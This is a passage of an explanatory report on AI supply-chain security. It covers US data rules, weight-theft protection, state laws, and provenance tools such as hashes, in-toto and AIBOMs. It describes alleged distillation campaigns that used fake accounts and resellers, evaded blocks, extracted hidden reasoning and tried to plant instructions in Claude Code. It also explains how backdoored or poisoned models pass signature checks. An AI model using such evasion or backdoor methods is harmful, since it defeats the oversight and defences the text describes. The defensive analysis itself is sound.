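Private plaintiffs have moved faster, even though the Justice Department's rule gives them no right to sue. Anderson and colleagues explain that these plaintiffs rely on the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which normally allows someone to intercept a communication if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending users' data to companies linked to countries of concern violates the rule, and that consent is therefore no defence.

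On 16 June 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*, but the ruling doesn't establish that the company broke the rule. Similar cases against Xandr and Google are pending in California. If the theory succeeds, it could also apply to an AI service that passes users' conversations to a covered person, and companies might fear private lawsuits more than enforcement by the department.

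### Is the rule too costly or too vague?

The Department of Justice expected the rule to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. It estimated that record-keeping alone would cost 1,400 small and medium-sized firms a total of $1.34 million a year, or about $960 each, and 100 large firms a total of $22.5 million, or $225,000 each. Audits and security measures would cost more, and $960 seems low for a small AI company that has to trace who can reach each dataset.

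Some companies asked for 12 to 18 months to prepare. The department delayed some duties until October 2025 but argued that a longer general delay would give hostile governments more time to collect data. One commenter pointed out that many businesses don't make separate "data transactions". An engineer fixing a product may routinely see user data as part of a worldwide workflow, so isolating the restricted access is expensive. The department replied that such a company could apply the security requirements to the whole workflow, as the commenter had suggested.

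The department also complained that critics rarely identified specific transactions the rule would disrupt. This is a reasonable reply to general complaints about cost, but companies have an obvious reason not to describe their dependence on Chinese suppliers in a public document.

Other commenters thought the definition of data brokerage was too vague, especially the words "similar commercial transactions". The department wanted a broad definition because a narrow one would be easy to evade. It also refused to create a safe harbour for sellers deceived by their customers, reasoning that a seller that took sensible precautions wouldn't have acted "knowingly" anyway.

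Companies that are still unsure can ask for an advisory opinion, which the department tries to provide within 30 days. But the request must concern a real transaction between named parties, so a developer can't ask about a hypothetical product design. The objection about vagueness is strongest for AI models, because researchers can often extract some training data with enough effort, and the rule doesn't indicate how much effort a seller should anticipate.

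Another objection was that properly anonymised data should be exempt. The department answered that combining anonymised datasets can often reveal people's identities, and that even anonymous data can show movements around a military base or weaknesses in a population's health. This is a good reason not to exempt all anonymised data, but it is less persuasive for data such as cropped X-rays.

### The advice on tampering

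In May 2025, NSA, CISA and the FBI published their guide to AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the integrity of data as well as its confidentiality, from the planning of an AI system through its operation. It recommends that organisations:

- track the provenance of their data, including each change to it
- use hashes to detect altered files and digital signatures to confirm who approved a revision
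- encrypt data in storage and in transit
- control who can read or change each dataset
- check data for poisoning and monitor the system for drift

Drift means that the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. For example, the assistant might get worse after Congress changed the benefit rules, even if no one attacked it. A sudden drop in accuracy is more suspicious, but a patient attacker could make tampering look like drift. An alert from a monitoring tool can therefore prompt an investigation, but it doesn't establish the cause.

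The guide's advice on web data covers attacks in which someone buys expired domains that a dataset links to and changes their content. The organisation that compiles the dataset can record a hash of each page, and a developer that downloads the pages later can discard any that no longer match. This catches changes made after the hash was recorded, but not pages that were already poisoned.

The guide gives sound advice but is voluntary, so developers have to follow it only where a contract or another law requires the same steps. The closest thing to a 2026 successor appears to be the joint guide on AI supply chains, whose current version dates from March. It is also voluntary, and it covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. The baseline practices that NSPM-11 ordered could make some of this advice binding on national security agencies.

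### What may a supplier do with government data?

Work under federal contracts is largely outside the Data Security Program, because the rule exempts transactions conducted under a grant, contract or other agreement with the US government. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, a hospital with a federal research grant gives access to bulk genomic data to a foreign laboratory that is a covered person. The deal would otherwise be prohibited, but it is exempt because the work is part of the federally funded research.

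The department reasons that the agency awarding the money can set its own conditions, but this works only if the agency does so. Protection for the benefits office's case files therefore depends on the contract and on laws that bind the agency, such as the Privacy Act of 1974. That act limits the disclosure of personal records and extends to contractors that run a record system for an agency.

OMB asks for contract terms that require a supplier to get consent before training commercial AI on non-public agency data. The assistant's contractor can still process case files to answer questions, since the agency is paying for that service. If the contract allowed it, the contractor could also fine-tune a model on those files for the benefits office alone. It would need consent to sell that model to other customers, because the case files would then have helped train a commercial product.

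An agency would have difficulty catching a supplier that ignored this ban, because it normally can't see what the supplier trains on, and nobody can determine that from the model's weights. A right to inspect training records would make the ban easier to enforce. Without that right, the agency depends on the supplier's honesty or on an employee who reports the violation.

### What no federal rule covers

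The table separates rules about access from rules about tampering for each kind of data.

| Data | Rules on who may see it | Rules on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text used for training | Mostly none, since the data is already public | No general rule for commercial models |
| Private records used for training | The Data Security Program, plus privacy laws for some industries | No general rule on checking for poison |
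| Customers' inputs | The same, plus contract terms | Mostly contract terms |
| Files the system can reach | The same | Agencies must protect the integrity of theirs, and some industries have similar duties |

The largest gap is in protecting the integrity of scraped training data for commercial models. Developers have no general federal duty to screen web pages for poisoned data, record where each document came from, or warn customers about problems they discover after release. Section 1513 could lead to such duties for the Pentagon's suppliers, but the department must write the rules first.

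The Data Security Program also covers only transactions that give foreign parties access to Americans' data, so an American developer can buy a training dataset from a Chinese company without triggering the rule. The Department of Justice added an example to make this clear. The limit is sensible for a rule against espionage, but it means the rule doesn't stop a hostile supplier from selling poisoned data.

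The labelling contract has the same weakness. The health-AI company could remove every name, pass its annual audit and keep perfect records while the labelling company deliberately marked a few hundred diseased scans as healthy. The rule would protect the patients' identities, but it wouldn't require anyone to check the labels.

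## What protects model weights from theft and copying?

No general federal law sets a minimum level of security for the weights of commercial AI models, so developers choose their own protections. California requires the largest developers to publish a description of their protections, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. These protections are meant to prevent theft of the file that holds the weights. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without the file, by collecting the model's answers. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

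### Why weights are worth stealing

The weights contain the results of a developer's spending on data, computing power and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is far cheaper, at an estimated computing cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

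Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets because a leading model's weights fill terabytes, and most staff can do their work without read access to the whole file. By contrast, an engineer can remember a model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and take it to a new job. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can give away some research methods.

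Model weights are large files, so defenders can slow their theft by using hardware to limit the rate of outgoing data. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 185 days at one megabit per second. The limit fails if even one copy is stored somewhere it doesn't apply, such as on an engineer's laptop.

RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. It cites Meta's first Llama model, which appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers, and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so its own security could not have prevented the leak.

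### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses RAND's vocabulary. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
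|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that let staff use the weights but make copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
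| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights while using them, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

NIST SP 800-171, the standard behind Level 2 of the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, is only one of dozens of measures that RAND lists for SL3. A company could therefore meet the Pentagon's usual rule for sensitive information and still be unable to stop a determined criminal group from stealing its weights.

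RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

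That disagreement is a reason not to treat the levels as measurements. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They cover only theft and copying. RAND left poisoning out of its analysis, so a developer could meet every SL4 measure and still train on poisoned web pages.

### What the laboratories say about their own security

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, with its model Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. Anthropic aimed ASL-3 mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, and its policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers.

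Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers to RAND's levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. These recommendations are for future capabilities, and the framework doesn't certify that Google has reached any of the levels.

Outsiders have little to check such statements against. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, says that no public statement shows where the laboratories stand on RAND's scale. It adds that developers are increasingly keeping weights inside data centres, but that researchers' machines, including laptops, sometimes still hold them. A developer that allows weights on those machines doesn't meet RAND's SL2, whatever other protections it has installed.

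Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed list of defences would help an attacker. But a developer could let an outside assessor examine the details and publish only the level reached and the date. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could do this work, though the Accord doesn't specifically call for it.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by staff or outsiders. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

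SB 53 doesn't specify how strong a developer's security must be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators left out a provision of an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to put cybersecurity protections in place before training a model. But SB 53 does require a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework promises that two people will approve each transfer of weights, a developer that transfers weights without both approvals breaks the law. Because developers are legally bound by what they publish, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework's promises to a minimum.

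A developer may remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Investigators could later compare that text with what the developer did.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026 and that the text uses California's language on frameworks, including the item on model weights.

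| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who must describe weight security | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after confirming it or having good reason to believe it happened |
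| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires a report of every theft. Both count unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and used it for espionage, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this part of the definition, even if it noticed promptly. Earlier drafts of California's law covered more incidents, but amendments recorded by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

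The harm requirement spares developers from reporting every suspicious login, but it is poorly suited to weight theft. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. A state that has stolen weights has a strong reason to avoid causing visible harm. A better rule would require developers to report a confirmed theft confidentially, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

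The penalties are also small, since one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that has to publish a framework. New York's law may become stricter, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations and ask for more reporting. Congress could override both laws, and Wiley Rein notes that separate state standards conflict with the Trump administration's push for a single federal one.

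### Federal controls and the European code

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that put export controls on the unpublished weights of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It later also withdrew a draft replacement for parts of the rule.

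Even in force, the rule would have done little to prevent theft, because export licences only restrict where law-abiding companies may send their weights. In 2026 the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, but suspending access doesn't make the stored weights harder to steal.

Other federal measures offer narrower protection. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies can help willing developers protect their models, and section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write rules that cover the weights of AI it buys. Criminal law applies after a theft. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

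The European Union asks for more detail than any of these American measures. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it must name the kinds of attacker its security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. It must then adopt the code's listed measures, such as encrypting weights, limiting who can access them and having outsiders test the defences, or explain equivalent ones. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would gain an attacker little. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to provide adequate cybersecurity whether or not they sign.

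### How distillation copies a model without its weights

Distillation requires only a model's answers. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the responses and trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights, and its developer never sees the teacher's.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model further.

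If each example took up ten kilobytes, the set would be about 100 megabytes, roughly one twenty-thousandth the size of two terabytes of weights. It could pass through the one-megabit limit described earlier in about 15 minutes. The transfer would also look like ordinary use, because the model is meant to answer questions.

According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model's developer still needs advanced chips. Distillation's main attraction is its low cost, because a team can pay once for an answer to a hard question and reuse it in training as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

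Distillation is not itself illegal, and many developers use it on their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a developer had permission to distill another company's model and whether it used deception to do so.

### What the September 2026 advisory alleges

On 8 September 2026, NSA, the FBI and CISA published their accusations against the six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The table combines the allegations reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

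| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, with 18 US models distilled in all |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to plant instructions in Claude Code |
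| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also allege that the companies got access by opening fraudulent accounts, sharing premium subscriptions among teams, and sending requests through resellers that remove identifying information. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to obtain reasoning that the provider meant to keep hidden.

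The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not claim Beijing ordered them. It also says that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Daily Maverick (2026) reports a further claim that distillation improves Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities.

The allegations are specific enough to dispute, since they name particular models and periods. But a list of targets and methods is weaker evidence than account records that an independent expert could examine, and the agencies have an interest in the result. Other sources support parts of the allegations. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the connection that lets other programs query a model. In the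 papers that Reuters reviewed, Chinese researchers openly describe using the outputs of American models. The papers are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but they don't establish that any of the six companies used fake accounts.

### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The Chinese government has denied the accusations and defended distillation. In July 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the charge lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models too. It cited how soon Chinese models follow American ones as a sign of independent work. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation "a common practice" and accused Washington of double standards,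 according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The timing argument is weak because a developer can add distilled examples late in training, after most of the work is finished. The charge of double standards is stronger, as Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But publishing weights invites others to build on them, whereas the advisory describes customers who hid their identities to get around a ban.

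American and Chinese officials also discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Training the same model with and without distilled data would show how much distillation contributes to its performance, but nobody has published that experiment. Until someone does, it is safer to call distillation one important factor than the main one. A company that distilled a strong teacher model but trained badly would still have a poor model. If distillation contributes only modestly, blocking it would slow Chinese developers less than Washington hopes.

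### Why checks on components do little against distillation

SBOMs, hash checks and exclusion orders all concern what goes into a system, so they don't address distillation. A company that distils a model is a customer, or poses as one, and does so without supplying anything to the model's developer or tampering with the system.

Measures that protect weights have a similar limit. OpenAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that it offered its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". This is a sound defence against theft of the file, but people can still use the API to collect the model's outputs and train another model on them, which is known as distillation.

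The relevant defences involve checking customers and monitoring how they use a model. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many queries one set of credentials can make, but someone with enough accounts can stay below it. For example, five million queries spread across 5,000 accounts over 100 days is ten per account per day, fewer than many honest customers make. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, and sharing information with competitors would help them recognise the same operator on other companies' services.

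Supply-chain rules could help with resellers. A developer could require any cloud company or aggregator that sells its model to verify customers and pass on their identities, much as the 2023 executive order proposed for foreign customers renting computers. That would close some of the routes in the advisory, but legitimate users would have less privacy and more paperwork. The requirement wouldn't bind grey-market proxies, which have no agreement with the developer.

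The agencies also suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. The altered answers could also affect American products, because several of the accused companies publish their weights and American businesses download them. If a Chinese developer trained a model on the altered answers, the flaws could end up in an American contractor's product built on that model.

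## Which technical standards exist, and what can they prove?

Existing standards can prove who signed a model's files, that the files haven't changed since and, with more effort, which recorded steps produced them. None can prove that the model behaves well. The standards for listing an AI system's components are newer than those for ordinary software, and the US and G7 documents that describe them are voluntary.

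### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value. Even a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated value. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but changing "dog" to "cog", a difference of one byte, gives a hash that begins e4c4d8f3.

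A hash is only useful if the person checking it gets the correct value from somewhere an attacker can't alter. If a download site displays the hash next to the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash as well.

A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this content, but not that the signer is honest or careful, or that nobody has stolen the key.

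### What happens when one byte changes

Suppose the contractor fine-tunes a model with eight billion weights for the benefits office's assistant. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, which the contractor splits into four files. The contractor runs SHA-256 on each file, lists the four hashes and signs the list. Before the agency's server loads the model, it checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those on the list.

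| What happened | Signature on the list | Hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed anything | Valid | All match | Model loads |
| Someone changed one byte of the third file after signing | Valid | Third file doesn't match | Model rejected |
| Someone changed the byte and corrected the hash on the list | Invalid | All match | Model rejected |
| Someone stole the private key, changed the byte and signed a new list | Valid | All match | Model loads |
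| The labelling firm planted a backdoor before the contractor signed | Valid | All match | Model loads |

A single byte is half of one of the assistant's eight billion weights, so changing it would probably make no visible difference to the answers, but the hash check still detects the change. Nathanson and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their loader accepted an unaltered file and rejected both a copy with one changed byte and a file in a format that can carry executable code.

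The backdoored model passes verification because the contractor computed the hashes after the poisoned examples had shaped the weights. The signature is genuine, and the files, which contain the backdoor, have not changed since they were hashed. Hashes and signatures prove that the files are the ones that were signed, and signed records of each step can also show how the model was made, but none of them proves that the model behaves as it should.

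Proof of identity still catches tampering on a download site or in storage. After an incident, it also lets the agency establish exactly which model it was running and who supplied it, which makes it harder for the supplier to deny responsibility.

### Signed records of each step

A signature on the finished files doesn't cover the steps that produced them. An open framework called in-toto does. For each step, the person or machine doing the work signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. The project's owner also signs a plan that lists the expected steps and who may perform them. The contractor's records might cover four steps:

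1. **Download.** The base model comes out, with hash A.
2. **Labelling.** The fine-tuning examples come out, with hash B.
3. **Fine-tuning.** Files A and B go in, and a new model comes out, with hash C.
4. **Compression.** Model C goes in, and a smaller version with less precise weights comes out, with hash D.

A checking program confirms that the right party signed each record and that the files leaving one step are the same ones that entered the next. If an intruder replaced the examples after labelling and before fine-tuning, the file entering the third step would not have hash B, and the check would fail. The check would miss poisoned examples written by the labelling firm itself, because every hash would still match.

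SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a buyer can trust records of how software was built. Level 1 of its build track requires such a record. At level 2, a hosted build service has to produce and sign the record, so a developer can't simply write it by hand. Level 3 adds protections that stop one build from interfering with another and keep the signing key out of reach of the code being built.

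These signed records are also called attestations, as was the form that software executives used to sign for federal agencies. A program can check a cryptographic record against the actual files, but a reader of the form mostly had to trust the executive.

Build records might have helped with the LiteLLM compromise. A stolen publishing token doesn't let an attacker forge a record from the project's build service, so a user who required one could have rejected a release uploaded with the token alone. Build records don't protect users if the attackers control the build service itself. Cesarano and Monperrus classify the LiteLLM attack as this kind, and warn that a compromised build system can produce malicious software with valid signatures.

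### SBOMs and AIBOMs

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two SBOM formats in wide use. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and the security non-profit OWASP maintains CycloneDX. Both now have fields for models and datasets, so a supplier can use either to write an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

A short AIBOM for the benefits office's assistant could look like this in CycloneDX. The names and hashes are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

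```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "casefile-assistant",
      "version": "2.3",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "91c7..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "open-base-8b",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4ae0..." }],
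          "properties": [{ "name": "training-data",
                           "value": "unknown to author" }]
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "examples" }] }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "examples",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "fine-tuning-examples",
      "supplier": { "name": "Example Labelling Ltd" },
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c25d..." }]
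    }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" entry identifies the base model, and the "data" entry identifies the fine-tuning examples and the firm that supplied them. The contractor also says that it doesn't know what the base model's developer trained on. CISA asks SBOM authors to separate information they don't have from information they are withholding, which helps a buyer see what missing information it can press the supplier to disclose.

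If researchers found a backdoor in the base model next year, the agency could search its AIBOMs for the hash beginning 4ae0 and quickly find every system built on it. The AIBOM wouldn't have revealed the backdoor beforehand.

A signature on an AIBOM proves who wrote it, but the contents can still be wrong. Before building their scanner, Nathanson and colleagues filled in AIBOMs by hand, including one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of their questions asked for information the developer hadn't published, and many of the available answers were statements nobody could verify. They concluded that an AIBOM should focus on information that someone can check. They also found that filling in AIBOMs by hand would be unsustainable at scale.

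Automation reduces the workload but can introduce inconsistencies. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that SBOM tools often produce different lists for the same software. When an agency compares two suppliers' lists, the differences may therefore come from the tools rather than the software.

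### How well do SPDX and CycloneDX cover AI?

Nathanson and colleagues compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with 26 fields they wanted for judging a model's security. They found counterparts for nine of the fields in SPDX and seven in CycloneDX. Both formats cover basics such as the model's name, version and licence. SPDX did better on evaluation results, and CycloneDX did better on hashes and file inventories. Fourteen fields had no counterpart in either format, including rules against unsafe file formats, the method used to compress a model, and the results of tests for backdoors.

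The totals depend on how generously one reads the formats. Nathanson and colleagues found no clear match in CycloneDX for a fine-tuned model's base model. But the example above records the base model under "pedigree", a general CycloneDX field for a component's ancestors, which another team could reasonably count as a match. The finding that neither format was designed around security tests seems more reliable than the exact scores.

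Adding fields for test results would be easier than getting reliable results to put in them. In a pilot with 30 items, one of the probes ranked contaminated material above clean material about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Behavioural tests like this one give only weak evidence, whereas a hash check detects a single changed byte among billions.

### What research systems have achieved

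*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source training platform of the same name that addresses the problem of unverifiable statements by writing the AIBOM itself. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the input and output files, then signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX AIBOM with its own key. Anyone with the public key can later check the signatures or compare a file with its recorded hash.

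The engineer can't run custom code on the AIBoMGen platform. This restriction is essential because code running beside the recording software could alter what it records. But it also limits who could use the platform, which currently supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, a common machine-learning toolkit. The assistant's contractor, for example, couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model.

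The records take little time to produce. In the tests, making the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds per training run, which was 3% of the shortest run (13 seconds) and about 0.2% of the longest (231 seconds). The tests used small models on a single consumer graphics card, so these percentages don't transfer directly to large models. But a machine that hashed one gigabyte per second would need only about 33 minutes for two terabytes of weights, a small fraction of a training run that lasts weeks. The main obstacle for large developers is more likely to be giving up control over the training process than the time spent hashing.

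Vandendriessche and colleagues also examined how an attacker could get around their platform:

| Target | Defence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files the engineer submits | Safe loading, format checks and isolation | A poisoned dataset in the correct format passes |
| The training process | Locked-down containers and signed records | An attacker who escapes the container could alter training |
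| Finished files | Hashes and signatures | A thief with the platform's private key could sign fakes |
| Access to the platform | An outside login service | A stolen login works, and the platform has no alarm for suspicious activity |

The dataset weakness matters most for AI, since the platform doesn't assess the quality of the data or the intent behind it. It would record the hash of a poisoned dataset and sign the result. An engineer could also plant a backdoor in a model elsewhere and submit that model as a starting point for more training. The AIBOM would include the starting model's hash but not its history. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest linking AIBOMs in future so that a buyer could trace each earlier model that a model was built from.

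AIBoMGen checks its own containers for known flaws with Trivy, the scanner that attackers broke into in 2026 and used to reach LiteLLM. Nothing suggests that the break-in affected AIBoMGen, but it shows that a platform for securing the supply chain also depends on outside software that attackers can compromise.

Buyers also need a way to act on signed records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines a component before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. Publishers would sign claims about training, such as which data, code and settings they used, and about the release, such as its file format, whether it contains executable code, and what permissions it needs. Each claim would include the hash of the files it describes, so nobody could attach it to a different model. The gate would then allow, quarantine or block the component.

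Suppose a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate would scan the files, quarantine the model and show the team what was missing. The team could convert the model to a safer format or ask the publisher for a signature. If the model tried to contact an outside server during a trial run in a sealed environment, the gate would block the model.

Tan and colleagues haven't yet reported any results. They plan to count an attack step as covered if at least one of the gate's rules reacts to it, so a gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score. They also plan to measure false alarms and how often staff make exceptions, which will better indicate whether the gate is practical to use. Many public models come without a signed training history, so a strict gate could quarantine much of what a team wants to use, and staff might start approving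 exceptions by habit.

### Why software methods fit AI badly

For some ordinary programs, an outsider can repeat the build from the same source code and get an identical file, so a different hash is a sign of tampering. An honest second training run of a large model produces different weights, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. An attacker who takes over a training cluster can also produce a backdoored model with a complete set of valid records. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that in-toto and SLSA only move the problem, because the buyer now has to trust whoever signs the records.

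Exact repetition is possible for some smaller models. Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% reproducibility after rerunning analyses in a simulated research environment. They tested decision trees that predict cancer outcomes, which are much easier to reproduce than a language model spread across thousands of chips.

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend separating training, which nobody can repeat exactly, from the steps that anyone can. In the contractor's four-step process, an auditor could download the base model again, repeat the compression and compare hashes. Only labelling and fine-tuning would depend on trust. They also mention checking whether a retrained model falls within an expected range. This could expose a developer that lied about its training method, but a range based on benchmark scores would miss a backdoor that leaves those scores unchanged, as the backdoors in Hu and colleagues'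 experiments did.

AI models can also have several parents. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only with a particular base model. A distilled model depends on its teacher as well as its own starting weights, and a merged model averages the weights of several others. In-toto can list two inputs to one step, but the contractor still has to get a record from each parent's developer. Those developers may be in different countries and have no obligation to provide one. If the teacher was a hosted model, its developer never released a file to hash, so the AIBOM could give only the service's name and the dates of use.

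Components also affect one another's behaviour in ways that no standard list records. An adapter may load onto the wrong version of its base model and give unpredictable answers. Instructions written for one model may not suit its replacement. A compressed model often keeps the original's name but can be worse at precise arithmetic. Each component can pass its own hash check even if nobody has tested the combination.

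Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse after three changes in two weeks: a rebuilt search index, a stricter output filter and new instructions for the model. If the operator didn't record which versions produced each answer, it can't tell which change was responsible. They propose a single file that specifies the exact version of every component and lists which ones belong together. Software developers already use these "lockfiles" for code libraries. The contractor could make one for a model it runs itself. For a hosted model, it would need the model developer's cooperation, because it can't store the weights or stop the developer from changing them.

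### What hardware attestation could add

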